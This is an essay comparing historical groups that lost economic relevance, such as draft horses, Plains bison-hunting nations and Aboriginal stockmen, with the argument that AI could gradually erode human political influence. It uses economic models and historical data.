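# Groups that lost economic and political relevance: historical cases and how AI differs

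## How economic relevance turns into political influence

Economic change has often left groups with less to offer the people around them. Engines replaced draft horses, and power looms replaced hand weavers. In Japan, a conscript army displaced the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Some governments found oil and came to depend less on taxpayers. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use such cases to argue about what would happen to people in general if machines could do most of their work. The worry is partly about income and partly about whether people lose political influence when others no longer need them.

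*Economic relevance* here means how much others lose if a group withholds its work, taxes, spending or property. *Political influence* means how far a group's wishes change what governments and other powerful bodies do. A group can have much of one and little of the other. In the 1950s so many East Germans left for the West that their government became alarmed, as the economist Hirschman (1978) recounts in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. The wall showed that the government needed these people, yet for the next 28 years they had very little say in how it ruled them.

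### Six levers

A lever is something a group can use to make others take account of it. The most familiar lever is work. When people strike or quit, employers lose output, and a state can lose the clerks and engineers who keep it running. The loss is smaller when there are substitutes, meaning other inputs that can do the same job. An employer who can replace strikers the next morning loses very little.

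Taxes give a group a similar hold on governments. If the group stops paying or earning, the government loses revenue, and collecting by force is expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on AI and human influence, points out that even the basic functions of democratic states depend on widespread voluntary compliance. Military service also gives a group influence, because a ruler whose subjects won't fight is vulnerable to foreign rivals. A ruler may also lose power at home if the police refuse orders. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that the need for motivated soldiers and educated workers pushed states to build schools and expand political rights.

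Voters can remove politicians from office. Unlike the sources of influence discussed so far, a vote doesn't lose weight when the voter loses their job, so an unemployed miner's ballot counts for as much as a banker's. Because the vote is the obvious hope for a displaced group, it matters how secure it is.

Property owners can influence a government by refusing to invest their property or by taking it elsewhere. Hirschman traces this idea to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay, because merchants could use it to send wealth abroad without a trace, so rulers could no longer seize it at will. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is stuck in the country where the land lies, while an owner of capital can leave to escape a tax, and the industry that the capital supported then stops. But Hirschman adds that today rich citizens often move money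 abroad when a government plans to tax their privileges or spread the gains of growth more evenly. Property also pays rent, which is income from owning something scarce rather than from working, so its owners can keep their influence after others have stopped needing their labor.

The last source of influence is the threat of disorder. Riots and revolts destroy property and sometimes bring down governments, and people can riot whether or not anyone needs their work. They do need numbers, organization and some chance that soldiers will not fire on them. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. This sequence suggests, but does not by itself prove, that rulers made concessions before the unrest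 reached them.

### Power in law and power in fact

Unlike the other levers, the vote comes from political institutions. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, distinguish *de jure* power, which political institutions assign (a vote, a seat in a legislature), from *de facto* power, which a group has through its wealth, weapons or ability to organize, whatever the law says. Reforms change *de jure* power directly, but they may leave *de facto* power untouched or even provoke the losers into building more of it.

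Their model has two groups, landowners and workers. In each period, the group with more total power sets the current labor market rules and the political system for the next period. The landowners want to hold wages below the market level. If the workers get the vote, the landowners have more to lose than before, so they put more into lobbying, bribery or armed gangs, and they can coordinate more easily because they are few. In the simplest version, this extra effort fully offsets the reform, so rules that hold down wages are just as likely under democracy as without it. Acemoglu and Robinson treat that result as a special case. Where democracy can restrain bribery and violence, the landowners recover only part of what they lost. But where labor rules are easier to change than the constitution, the model also allows a "captured democracy", in which elections continue for a long time and the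 landowners still get the economic rules they want.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the American South after the Civil War as one example. Slavery had ended, but planters still depended on cheap Black labor. They kept it cheap by agreeing among themselves on hiring, hindering workers from moving away, taking away their votes, and using violence, including lynching. The workers' high economic relevance gave the planters a motive to repress them. Being needed gives a group political influence only if the group can withhold what others need. In their model, landowners gain less from repression when other industries compete productively for the same workers, so they have less reason to use it.

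### Why a vote is worth more than a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why rich elites would grant the vote to the poor even if it led to higher taxes on the rich. The poor can revolt only at certain moments, perhaps during a slump or a lost war, and they know that the elite may break a promise of future payments once the threat has passed. Because of this commitment problem, the promise does not calm them, but the vote does, since it lets them set taxes in quiet years as well.

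The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let T be the most that the poor can gain from redistribution in a year, β the weight they give to next year compared with this one (a number between 0 and 1), and q the chance in any year that a revolt is possible. With the vote, the poor receive T every year. Under an elite that pays only when it is frightened, they receive T now and later only in the dangerous years:

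- value of the vote: T / (1 − β)
- value of the elite's promise: T + βqT / (1 − β)

If β is 0.95, a value chosen purely for illustration, the vote is worth 20T. The promise is worth 2.9T if revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and 18.1T if it is possible in nine. The poor compare these sums with what they would get from a revolt, which in the model always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. The elite gives them the vote when the promise is worth less to them than revolting and the vote is worth at least as much.

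A group that can threaten revolt nearly all the time may never get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying it to prevent revolt, which makes promises of future payment believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while a narrow oligarchy kept control. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled the rural vote.

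Britain fits the main argument better. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced his reform bill in 1831 after years of riots, he said he opposed universal suffrage and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. During the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need and was largely hostile. A sharp downturn followed, and in July 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The delay in the 1850s is the most telling evidence, because Russell was already arguing that reform would prevent radicalism and lacked only the crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes played some part: changes in elite values, factions looking for new supporters,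 and pressure from the middle class. They think these mattered especially for women's suffrage.

Later research supports the theory more broadly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written when Acemoglu and Robinson shared the prize with Simon Johnson, reports strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large popular mobilizations. It also describes the other half of the commitment problem. Reformers may offer to compensate an elite for giving up power, but once the elite has lost it, nobody has much reason to keep paying. Any buyout, a payment to a group for giving up a right or a post, has this problem.

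For a group that is losing its relevance, the theory's weak point is its assumption that nobody can take votes back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that once people can vote and have formed parties, excluding them hurts those in power. It can still happen, as it did in France. The country introduced universal male suffrage after its revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the year after. The promise of a vote lasts as long as breaking it would hurt the powerful, and much of that harm comes from the other levers.

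### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with an employer or a government can leave, which Hirschman calls *exit*, or stay and press for change by protest, petition, strike or vote, which he calls *voice*. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) model this choice as a game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, accept the loss, or protest, which has some downside for the citizen. If the citizen protests, the government can return what it took or keep it and risk the citizen leaving. It returns what it took only if the citizen would otherwise leave and the citizen's continued cooperation is worth more to the government than what it took (L > 1, where L is the value of that cooperation).

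East Germans plausibly met the first condition for decades but not the second. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave them a way out, and the East German regime collapsed later that year. In this model, exit also includes moving one's savings, working less or voting for another party.

Losing economic relevance lowers L. Once L drops below 1, the right to leave doesn't help, because the government would rather keep what it took than keep the citizen. The model therefore implies a threshold. A group might lose much of its usefulness and still get its way, then lose slightly more and be ignored.

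Voice does not always need the threat of exit behind it, though. Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have complained loudest. Many nineteenth-century emigrants to America were actual or potential socialists and reformers, and a study of Italy before the First World War found that higher emigration went with a lower socialist vote. Hirschman even suggests that these departures made it safer for European governments to extend the vote to those who stayed. People with nowhere to go may have more reason to organize. A government that fears exit may improve conditions, but it may also stop people from leaving. Ireland lost about 15 people per thousand a year to emigration between 1956 and 1961 and responded with a national plan to develop the economy, while East Germany responded to a similar problem by building a wall.

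### The argument about AI

Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to humanity as a whole. They observe that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though with many failures, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep these institutions serving them partly through deliberate control, as when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to educate them and avoid enraging them, whatever its leaders would prefer. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence may well be the larger one, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

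Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, but AI might in time do nearly all cognitive work and remove the need for human workers. Payments for labor make up about 60% of US GDP and household spending about 70%, so people who lost their wages would also lose much of their power to steer production by what they buy. Their political influence would weaken too. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens, much as oil states do. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and surveillance could help the government break up protests before they grew. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

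Two further steps make the process hard to stop. First, where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Second, a loss of influence in one area spreads to others, since companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money lobbying for laws that favor more of it. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports citizens out of AI revenue, they have an income but lose their leverage over the state and become dependent on it. Even without a sudden seizure of power by machines, the process ends with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

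AI would weaken several levers of influence at once: work, taxes, military service and the threat of disorder. People would keep the legal right to vote, but with less power to back it up, and property owners would keep their property. Individual steps in this argument can be disputed, but its central claim implies that a group should lose influence as it loses economic relevance, which can be tested against history. Groups that became poor and lost their political voice after a machine replaced them would support the claim. A group that kept getting its way for decades after others stopped needing it would count against the claim, unless it had kept some other lever. Acemoglu and Robinson's work gives reasons to expect a few such groups, since wealth and organization can outlast a group's usefulness.

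We can compare the historical cases by asking four questions about each group: what others needed it for, what replaced it, which of the six levers it held, and what happened afterwards to its income and its influence, which may have changed in different directions.

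## Draft horses and the engine

Horses could not vote, own property, go on strike or riot. People kept them mainly because they were useful, so their history shows what can happen to a group that has little else to protect it. Economists have argued for decades about whether machines could replace human workers as engines replaced horses.

### Growth, then collapse

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to the economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). Railroads replaced the stagecoach in those years, and some people expected canals, trains or even bicycles to make horses unnecessary. But the historian Matthew Lowenstein explains in an interview with the Hoover Institution that although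 trains took over long journeys, they also greatly increased the number of people and goods that had to be carried to and from the station. These extra short trips created more work for horses than the long ones had provided.

The internal combustion engine could do the short trips too, and eventually the farm work. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak on American farms at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. The agricultural census, in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, counted 7.6 million in 1950, more than 70% below the peak, and just under 3 million in 1959, 89% below it. The table shows this decline alongside the spread of the tractor, with animal counts from *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) and tractor figures from Olmstead and Rhode.

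| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 72% (1959) | 97% |

### Why tractors spread slowly

The first gasoline tractors were huge. They could plow but not weed between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could work among row crops. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and for reaching scattered fields. By the early 1940s most farms could have done without horses, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Yet in 1940 about 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

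Tractors also slowed their own adoption for a while by making horses cheaper to buy and feed. Owners would sell a grown horse for whatever it fetched, and between 1915 and 1925 the price of a mature horse fell by more than half after inflation. Tractors freed land that had grown feed, which made feed cheaper. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to the South, where the extra supply helped keep animals competitive.

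Breeders reacted much faster than farmers. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the ratio of price to cost drops below 1, raising a colt loses money. They estimate that a lasting 10% fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by about 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, the number of licensed stud animals in six important breeding states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier, and horses made up only 15 to 30% of new pulling power on farms. The average age of the animals already at work rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Anyone who looked only at the number of working horses would have noticed the change a decade or more after the breeders did.

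### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

People often answer fears about automation with the law of comparative advantage, which also applied to horses. Even if a machine is better at everything, a weaker worker can still add something by taking the job where the machine's lead is smallest, which frees the machine for other work.

Suppose that in one day a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. These are round numbers for illustration. A farmer who has one of each must plow 3 acres a day and can sell whatever hauling capacity is left:

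- **Tractor alone:** it plows for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest.
- **Horse hauls:** the horse adds 5 ton-miles, for a total of 25.
- **Horse plows 1 acre:** the tractor has only 2 acres left to plow and hauls 30 ton-miles.

The horse should plow, because that frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles a day. If p is the price of hauling one ton-mile and c is the daily cost of the horse, the farmer gains from keeping it only if 10p > c. With a price of 20 cents and upkeep of $1, the horse brings in $2 and is worth keeping. If trucks and tractors push the price down to 5 cents, it brings in 50 cents and the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will cover the horse's upkeep.

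A better tractor doesn't necessarily make the horse's work more valuable. If a new model is twice as fast at both plowing and hauling, a horse that plows an acre still frees the tractor to haul only 10 more ton-miles, because the tractor would have plowed that acre in half the time. Faster tractors also make hauling cheaper, so those ton-miles are worth less.

Keeping a horse stopped paying even though feed became cheaper as the price of the horse's work fell, partly because feed was only part of the upkeep. Farmers spent 792 million hours caring for draft animals in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal, according to official estimates in Olmstead and Rhode's paper, and cheaper oats did not reduce that time. In the example, if feed makes up half of the $1 upkeep, halving its price still leaves a cost of 75 cents against earnings of 50. Horses also ate on days when they did no work. By 1956,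 about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules worked them on fewer than ten days a year, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* by the government economist Csorba (1959).

Investment also shifted toward machines. Horses needed implements to pull, but manufacturers were increasingly designing larger ones for tractors. Csorba estimates that the number of horse-drawn mowers fell from about 2.6 million in 1941 to 355,000 in 1956, while tractor-drawn mowers rose from 314,000 to 2.1 million. As a result, a horse's daily output changed little while a tractor's kept rising. It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed, but together they explain why cheap feed could delay the horse's decline but not stop it.

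### Leontief's comparison with workers

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief thought machines could displace human workers as they had displaced horses. He explained why in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, which made the mental work of guiding them more valuable and raised wages, but that computers would replace mental work too. Workers could keep their jobs for a time by accepting lower pay, much as smaller oat rations could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. But machines could keep improving indefinitely after wages had fallen as far as they could. People were spending a growing share of their income on services, which created new jobs, but Leontief expected that shift to slow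 once services made up most of the economy, while computers kept replacing service workers.

The usual reason for doubting that human labor will go the way of horse labor is that wages and employment have mostly grown since the mid-nineteenth century. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that someone in the early 1900s could have cited decades of growth to defend the horse too. Unlimited human wants don't guarantee demand for human labor either. Demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century, with little effect on demand for horses.

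The economist Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, thinks comparing workers to horses misses why horses did so badly. Horses had only one skill, pulling and pushing, so one better machine could replace them almost everywhere. Many truck drivers also sell, take inventory and make repairs, so if they lose their jobs they can move into many others at similar pay. Accountants, with years of specialized training, are more like horses. This is a good reply when automation reaches one occupation at a time, but it is weaker if machines take over many at once, because the jobs that displaced workers would move into may be disappearing too.

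### Can people use the new machines?

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Tabarrok (2025) relies heavily on the fact that people can drive tractors and horses cannot. Food is far cheaper than it used to be, but farmers still earn a living because machinery lets each of them produce so much more. As AI spreads, he expects new tools and capital to raise people's output in the same way.

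He also argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning the engines' advantage was about the same in every task. If AI's advantage over people is large in some tasks and small in others, people can specialize where it is small. In the tractor example, if the tractor had become twice as fast at hauling but no faster at plowing, the acre the horse plowed would have freed the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10. Tabarrok concedes that wages could still fall if the price of what people make drops faster than their output rises. He would worry most about fairly expensive robots with humanlike intelligence, which would replace many workers without adding much to growth.

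Horses had long benefited from equipment. A horse could pull far more on a canal than on a road, and horse-drawn mowers and planters made it more productive on the farm. That ended when the same equipment worked better behind an engine. People's ability to use tools will protect their wages only as long as the best tools still need people.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formal version of this condition. In its model, as automation nears completion, total labor income depends on the share of tasks that still require people, how much technology boosts people in those tasks, and how productive the surrounding economy is, including its stock of capital. If the share of tasks falls from 10% to 1%, the combined effect of the other two factors must grow tenfold to keep labor income constant. The model allows for such growth but doesn't guarantee it,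 so labor income could survive full automation but might not.

People could also lose tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues model production as a series of steps, where firms can let AI run several neighboring steps as one chain. Because handing work back and forth is costly, a firm may leave a step to AI when the steps on either side are already automated, even if a person would be relatively better at it.

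### Where would the money go?

The economist Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that demand for human work would vanish only if people disappeared from the supply chain of every product. A cup of coffee, for example, contains the work of a barista, a roaster, a trucker and a farmer. When AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which may well involve more human work. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on goods, while today about two-thirds goes to services, where workers receive a larger share of the income. Albrecht also cites experiments in which exclusivity raised the value of a human-made artwork by 44% and of an AI-made one by only 21%.

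He gives an example in which human labor disappears from 85% of the economy, and at least 30% of spending on the remaining 15% pays for human work. Labor's share of all spending is then at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%, and total pay could still rise if the economy grew enough.

Albrecht himself presents the best counterargument, which comes from the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell argues that AI can keep inventing new products that compete with human services for people's money and time. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the US soda market, but its share fell below 20% as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. The 4.5% figure assumes that 15% of spending stays with products that need people, and Trammell doubts that assumption.

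Zero is also too strict a test, because demand for horses never fell that far. By 2003 the country had about 9.2 million horses, by the industry estimate that Kilby considers the most complete, and most were kept for recreation. That demand did not help the millions of draft horses that farmers no longer needed. If labor's share fell from about 60% today to 4.5%, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. Even then, the pay might go to a small number of performers, carers and craftspeople.

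### What horses lacked

Most displaced horses seem to have lived out their lives. Csorba reports that the number on farms fell by 314,000 in 1940, while federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6% of that figure. By 1956 the proportion had risen to 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. These figures exclude any horses slaughtered elsewhere. Olmstead and Rhode think affection played a part, since many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. But they did not raise replacements. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and farmers could use that land to grow food for sale.

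Horses had no property to live on when their work lost its value. People can own shares in the machines that replace them, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5% of all wealth. A displaced worker with no savings and no share of someone else's profits gains little just because humans as a group own the machines.

Horses also could not organize or vote. Leontief joked that if they had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the defense budget. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", and he proposed shorter working hours and payments to support family incomes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt.

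Horses also had no control over their own numbers. When demand for them fell, breeders raised fewer colts, and within a few decades few unwanted horses were left. Employers do not decide how many children people have. If demand for human work fell as quickly, most of the workers would still be there. They would be competing for fewer jobs, but they could also press for a share of what the machines produced.

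## Hunter-gatherers, pastoralists and colonized peoples

Many peoples, including hunter-gatherers, fed and governed themselves for thousands of years without being useful to any state. When a state expanded toward them, what happened to them depended largely on whether its rulers wanted their labor, land, trade or help in war, and for how long.

### Early states and the people they could not tax

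In *The Golden Age of the Barbarians* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Against the Grain*, the political scientist James Scott argues that early states had little use for most of the people around them. These states depended on grain. Cereals grow above ground and ripen at about the same time, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it and take part of it. Hunters, herders, fishers and farmers who kept shifting their fields were hard to track and tax. As a state grew, it absorbed some of these neighbors, while others, perhaps most, moved beyond its reach.

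People also left states to escape taxes, conscription, epidemics and failed harvests, and rulers replaced them by raiding for slaves, fighting wars for captives and resettling people by force. Rulers needed these workers badly, but as with the planters of the American South, the need mostly gave them a reason to use coercion. The risk that people would flee limited this coercion somewhat. The archaeologist Guy Middleton (2019), in a review of *Against the Grain*, notes that rulers who wanted a taxable surplus had to control people without driving them away.

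Scott calls the period from the first states until about 1600 a "golden age for barbarians", using "barbarian" ironically for anyone who lived outside a state. For most of that time these people were the majority of humanity. If Scott is right, being useless to a state did a group little harm as long as the state could not reach it or did not want its land.

Several archaeologists think Scott oversimplifies. In a 2019 journal symposium on his book, Rod Campbell accuses him of building his case on two unusually controlling regimes, the Third Dynasty of Ur in Mesopotamia and the short-lived Qin dynasty in China, and of ignoring some 2,000 years of complex Chinese societies before the Qin. Campbell also points out that many early states collected taxes as labor. A ruler could order people to work on his land whatever they grew at home, so tuber growers were more useful to him than Scott suggests.

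Jade d'Alpoim Guedes, in *An archaeobotanical perspective*, agrees that cereals are easier to tax but doubts that farming differed so sharply inside and outside states. On the Tibetan plateau, wheat and barley became staples even where no state ruled. In the Philippines, recent research suggests that intensive rice farming allowed the Ifugao to resist the Spanish.

The narrower claim about grain has better support. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, find that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while more productive land had no similar effect. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, mapped data on 868 cultures onto a family tree of languages to estimate which traits came first. Grain probably came before states and predicted later taxation, whereas intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause.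 They caution that their model's assumptions limit any causal reading and that some samples are small. These studies support Scott's account of why states wanted grain farmers, but they don't test how well everyone else lived.

### The steppe loses its military advantage

Both distance and military strength protected the herding peoples of the Eurasian steppe. Their mounted archers could raid farming states, whose rulers often paid them to stay away or hired them to fight others. Some steppe peoples built empires. *Against the Mane* (2019), a commentary on Scott's book, argues that defining the state by grain, walls and tax collection makes it hard to classify these societies as anything but barbarians.

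Hiring out as soldiers may have hurt the herders in the long run. According to Middleton's summary of Scott, outside mercenaries helped states grow stronger at their neighbors' expense. From the seventeenth century, Russia and Qing China pushed into the steppe with firearms, cannon and lines of forts. The Dzungars, the last major steppe power, also had guns but could not match the Qing, who could supply large armies far from home. Qing forces destroyed the Dzungar state in the 1750s, and war and smallpox killed much of its population. After that, the two empires had little reason to pay steppe peoples for peace.

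### Colonies that wanted labor and colonies that wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies where the colonizers lived off the work of conquered people from settler colonies, where they wanted the land and treated its inhabitants as an obstacle. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), he described a "logic of elimination" in these settler colonies. It sometimes took the form of genocide, but Wolfe distinguished it from genocide because settlers could also eliminate a people as a separate society by expelling or assimilating them.

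Spanish silver mining in the Andes belongs to the first kind. From 1573, the colonial government drafted about one-seventh of the adult men from many Andean communities to work in the mines. The Spanish had a reason to preserve these communities because they supplied the miners, but the miners still had very little say, and the draft lasted for more than two centuries.

In *The Settler Complex* (2013), Wolfe treats the removal of Native Americans from the southeastern United States and the spread of plantation slavery there as parts of one process. The government uprooted some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of Black people onto the land to grow cotton. Slaveholders preserved enslaved people as valuable property, and the enslaved population kept growing after imports ended in 1808. Native people had no such value to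 the settlers. Neither group had any political influence, so their different treatment depended on whether the powerful wanted them there.

Wolfe gives several reasons why settlers didn't simply put Native people to work. It was unwise to depend on people they were trying to remove. Native workers could also escape to friends and relatives nearby, so employers preferred workers who had nowhere to go. Imported diseases killed a great many Native people. Settlers said that Natives were lazy and unreliable, but colonists elsewhere employed the same people. In Fiji, colonists dismissed Fijians as workers and brought in South Asians under contract. In Queensland, planters shipped in Fijians to cut sugar cane so that they would not have to rely on Aboriginal people.

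The difference also affected later politics. Black Americans in the 1950s and 1960s demanded equal treatment with whites. For Native Americans, equal treatment could mean losing their separate status and land, and they were too few for the vote alone to protect them.

Critics object that settler colonies often exploited and eliminated the same people, or moved from one to the other. Wolfe himself lists the Australian cattle industry as an exception, because it needed Aboriginal workers as well as Aboriginal land.

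### The Great Lakes nations after 1815

From the mid-seventeenth century to the end of the War of 1812, Native nations around the Great Lakes held a much stronger position because rival empires wanted both their furs and their warriors. *The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes how Algonquian-speaking peoples and Europeans developed shared customs for trade, diplomacy and settling disputes during this period. Their frequent misunderstandings were useful because each side tried to justify what it wanted in terms the other would accept. According to White, this arrangement required weak state authority and a fairly even balance of power.

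White does not think the fur trade had made these nations helpless. Under the French, they used European goods in everyday life but did not depend on them for survival. Exchange was also political. The French gave presents, as allies were expected to, and Algonquians called the French governor "father", meaning someone who was generous and settled quarrels.

After Britain defeated France, its commanders cut back presents to Native peoples because, with no rival empire left, they saw less need to win their friendship. In 1763 a coalition that included the Ottawa leader Pontiac attacked British posts and captured several. The threat of further disorder led the British to resume the presents, which trade alone had not persuaded them to maintain. American independence then revived the old rivalry, because Britain needed Native allies to defend Canada and the allies needed British weapons and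 food.

The Treaty of Ghent ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States. British negotiators had asked for a protected Native territory but dropped the demand. The treaty promised to restore Native nations' prewar rights and possessions, but nobody enforced that promise. According to the National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line*, many Native people felt that the British had abandoned them. British commercial interest was shifting from furs to grain and raw materials, and the Americans saw little need for military alliances with Native peoples once the British had gone. American territories and then states took over the region, and in the following decades the U.S. government pushed many of the Native nations there west of the Mississippi.

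It is hard to say how much each loss contributed, but the end of the imperial rivalry seems to have mattered more than the decline of the fur trade. American companies went on buying furs around the Great Lakes into the 1830s, so trade declined gradually, while the alliance ended almost at once. During the rivalry, a nation that fell out with one power could turn to the other without having to move. Afterwards it could deal with only one power, whose citizens wanted the nation's land for farms.

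### The slaughter of the bison

The nations of the Great Plains depended on the bison for food, clothing, shelter and tools. Hunting made them some of the richest peoples in North America and let them live without working for settlers. In treaties of the late 1860s several of them gave up large areas of land in return for regular payments, public goods and exclusive hunting rights. These treaties were buyouts with the usual commitment problem, because the nations had no sure way to make the government keep its promises once they had given up the land.

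In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn bison hides into commercial leather. Many hide hunters followed, and by one estimate exports to England and France reached a million hides in 1875. The US government did not protect the hunting rights it had promised Native people. American commanders encouraged the killing because they believed Native people would not settle on reservations while there were bison to hunt. The bison population fell from about 8 million to fewer than 500, and by 1883 the last free herds in the United States were gone.

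Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, measured how the slaughter affected the people who had relied on bison. They counted a nation as exposed if its territory overlapped the area of rapid slaughter and bison had been one of its main foods. This excluded nations like the Mandan of present-day North Dakota, who had bison nearby but lived mainly by farming and traded for meat. They compared the exposed nations with Native nations that had never relied on bison.

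To measure the immediate effect, they used the heights of nearly 9,000 Native Americans, which a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded between 1889 and 1903. They compared the heights of people in bison nations born before and after the bison vanished, then subtracted the change over the same years in the other nations. They set the cutoff at 1886 because pemmican, a preserved mix of bison meat, fat and berries, could last about three years after the final hunts. Before the slaughter, people in bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than people in the comparison group. Among those born afterwards, nearly all of that advantage disappeared. Heights in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1870, which makes it more plausible that the slaughter caused the change.

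The later measures are just as bleak:

| Outcome | Bison nations compared with nations that never relied on bison |
|---|---|
| Children surviving, mothers born after the slaughter began (1900 census) | about 16 percentage points fewer |
| Men aged 20 to 65 reporting an occupation (1900 census) | about 19 percentage points fewer |
| Income per person on reservations, 1945–2019 | about 25% lower |

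The income gap was about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, and average income on reservations that year was $11,781. The gap did not narrow between 1945 and 2019. Feir and colleagues found that it was not explained by terrain, culture, wars, railways, the Dust Bowl, farmland quality, the breakup of reservation land or differences in self-government.

The 1900 census results depend more heavily on the controls because the census allows only a comparison between nations at one date. The income figures cover people living on reservations and leave out anyone who left and did well. On the other hand, the comparison group had also suffered colonization, so the gap shows only the additional harm from losing the bison.

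The income gap lasted partly because Native Americans generally needed a government agent's permission to leave a reservation, and most could not move freely until decades after the bison slaughter. Cattle ranching would have suited many former hunters, but loans were scarce and agents resisted it, as the government was pushing farming instead. Feir and colleagues find that bison nations with better access to credit in 1870 moved more readily into industries that needed capital, and later closed more of the income gap. The whole region also fell behind, with slower settlement and fewer banks, so there was less work nearby.

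Plains hunters lost the property that had let them live independently of outsiders. They then depended on a government that would lose little by neglecting them, and in the early 1880s food supplies were inadequate or missing. Their loss differed from the draft horse's because nobody had invented a cheaper substitute for them, and few outsiders had needed their labor to begin with.

### Aboriginal cattle workers

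In northern Australia, settlers took Aboriginal land for cattle and then relied on Aboriginal people to work it. Aboriginal stockmen and their families often lived on large ranches, called stations, that covered their own ancestral country. Many received rations and little or no cash. In 1966 the national arbitration commission ruled that cattle stations in the Northern Territory must pay Aboriginal workers the same legal minimum wages as other workers, with full effect from December 1968. In the years that followed, many Aboriginal workers lost their jobs, and whole families moved to settlements and towns.

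Station owners had warned of this at the hearings, and some people still blame the ruling. Others point to fences, trucks and helicopters, which were cutting the number of stockmen a station needed anyway. Wider access to welfare benefits and the workers' own decisions to leave also complicate the story. The two main explanations are compatible, as a simple example shows. Suppose a stockman's work is worth $50 a week to the owner and keeping him costs $20:

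- **Equal wages alone** raise the cost to $40, and the owner still gains $10.
- **Helicopters alone** cut the value of his work to $30, and the owner again gains $10.
- **Both together** leave work worth $30 at a cost of $40, and the stockman loses his job.

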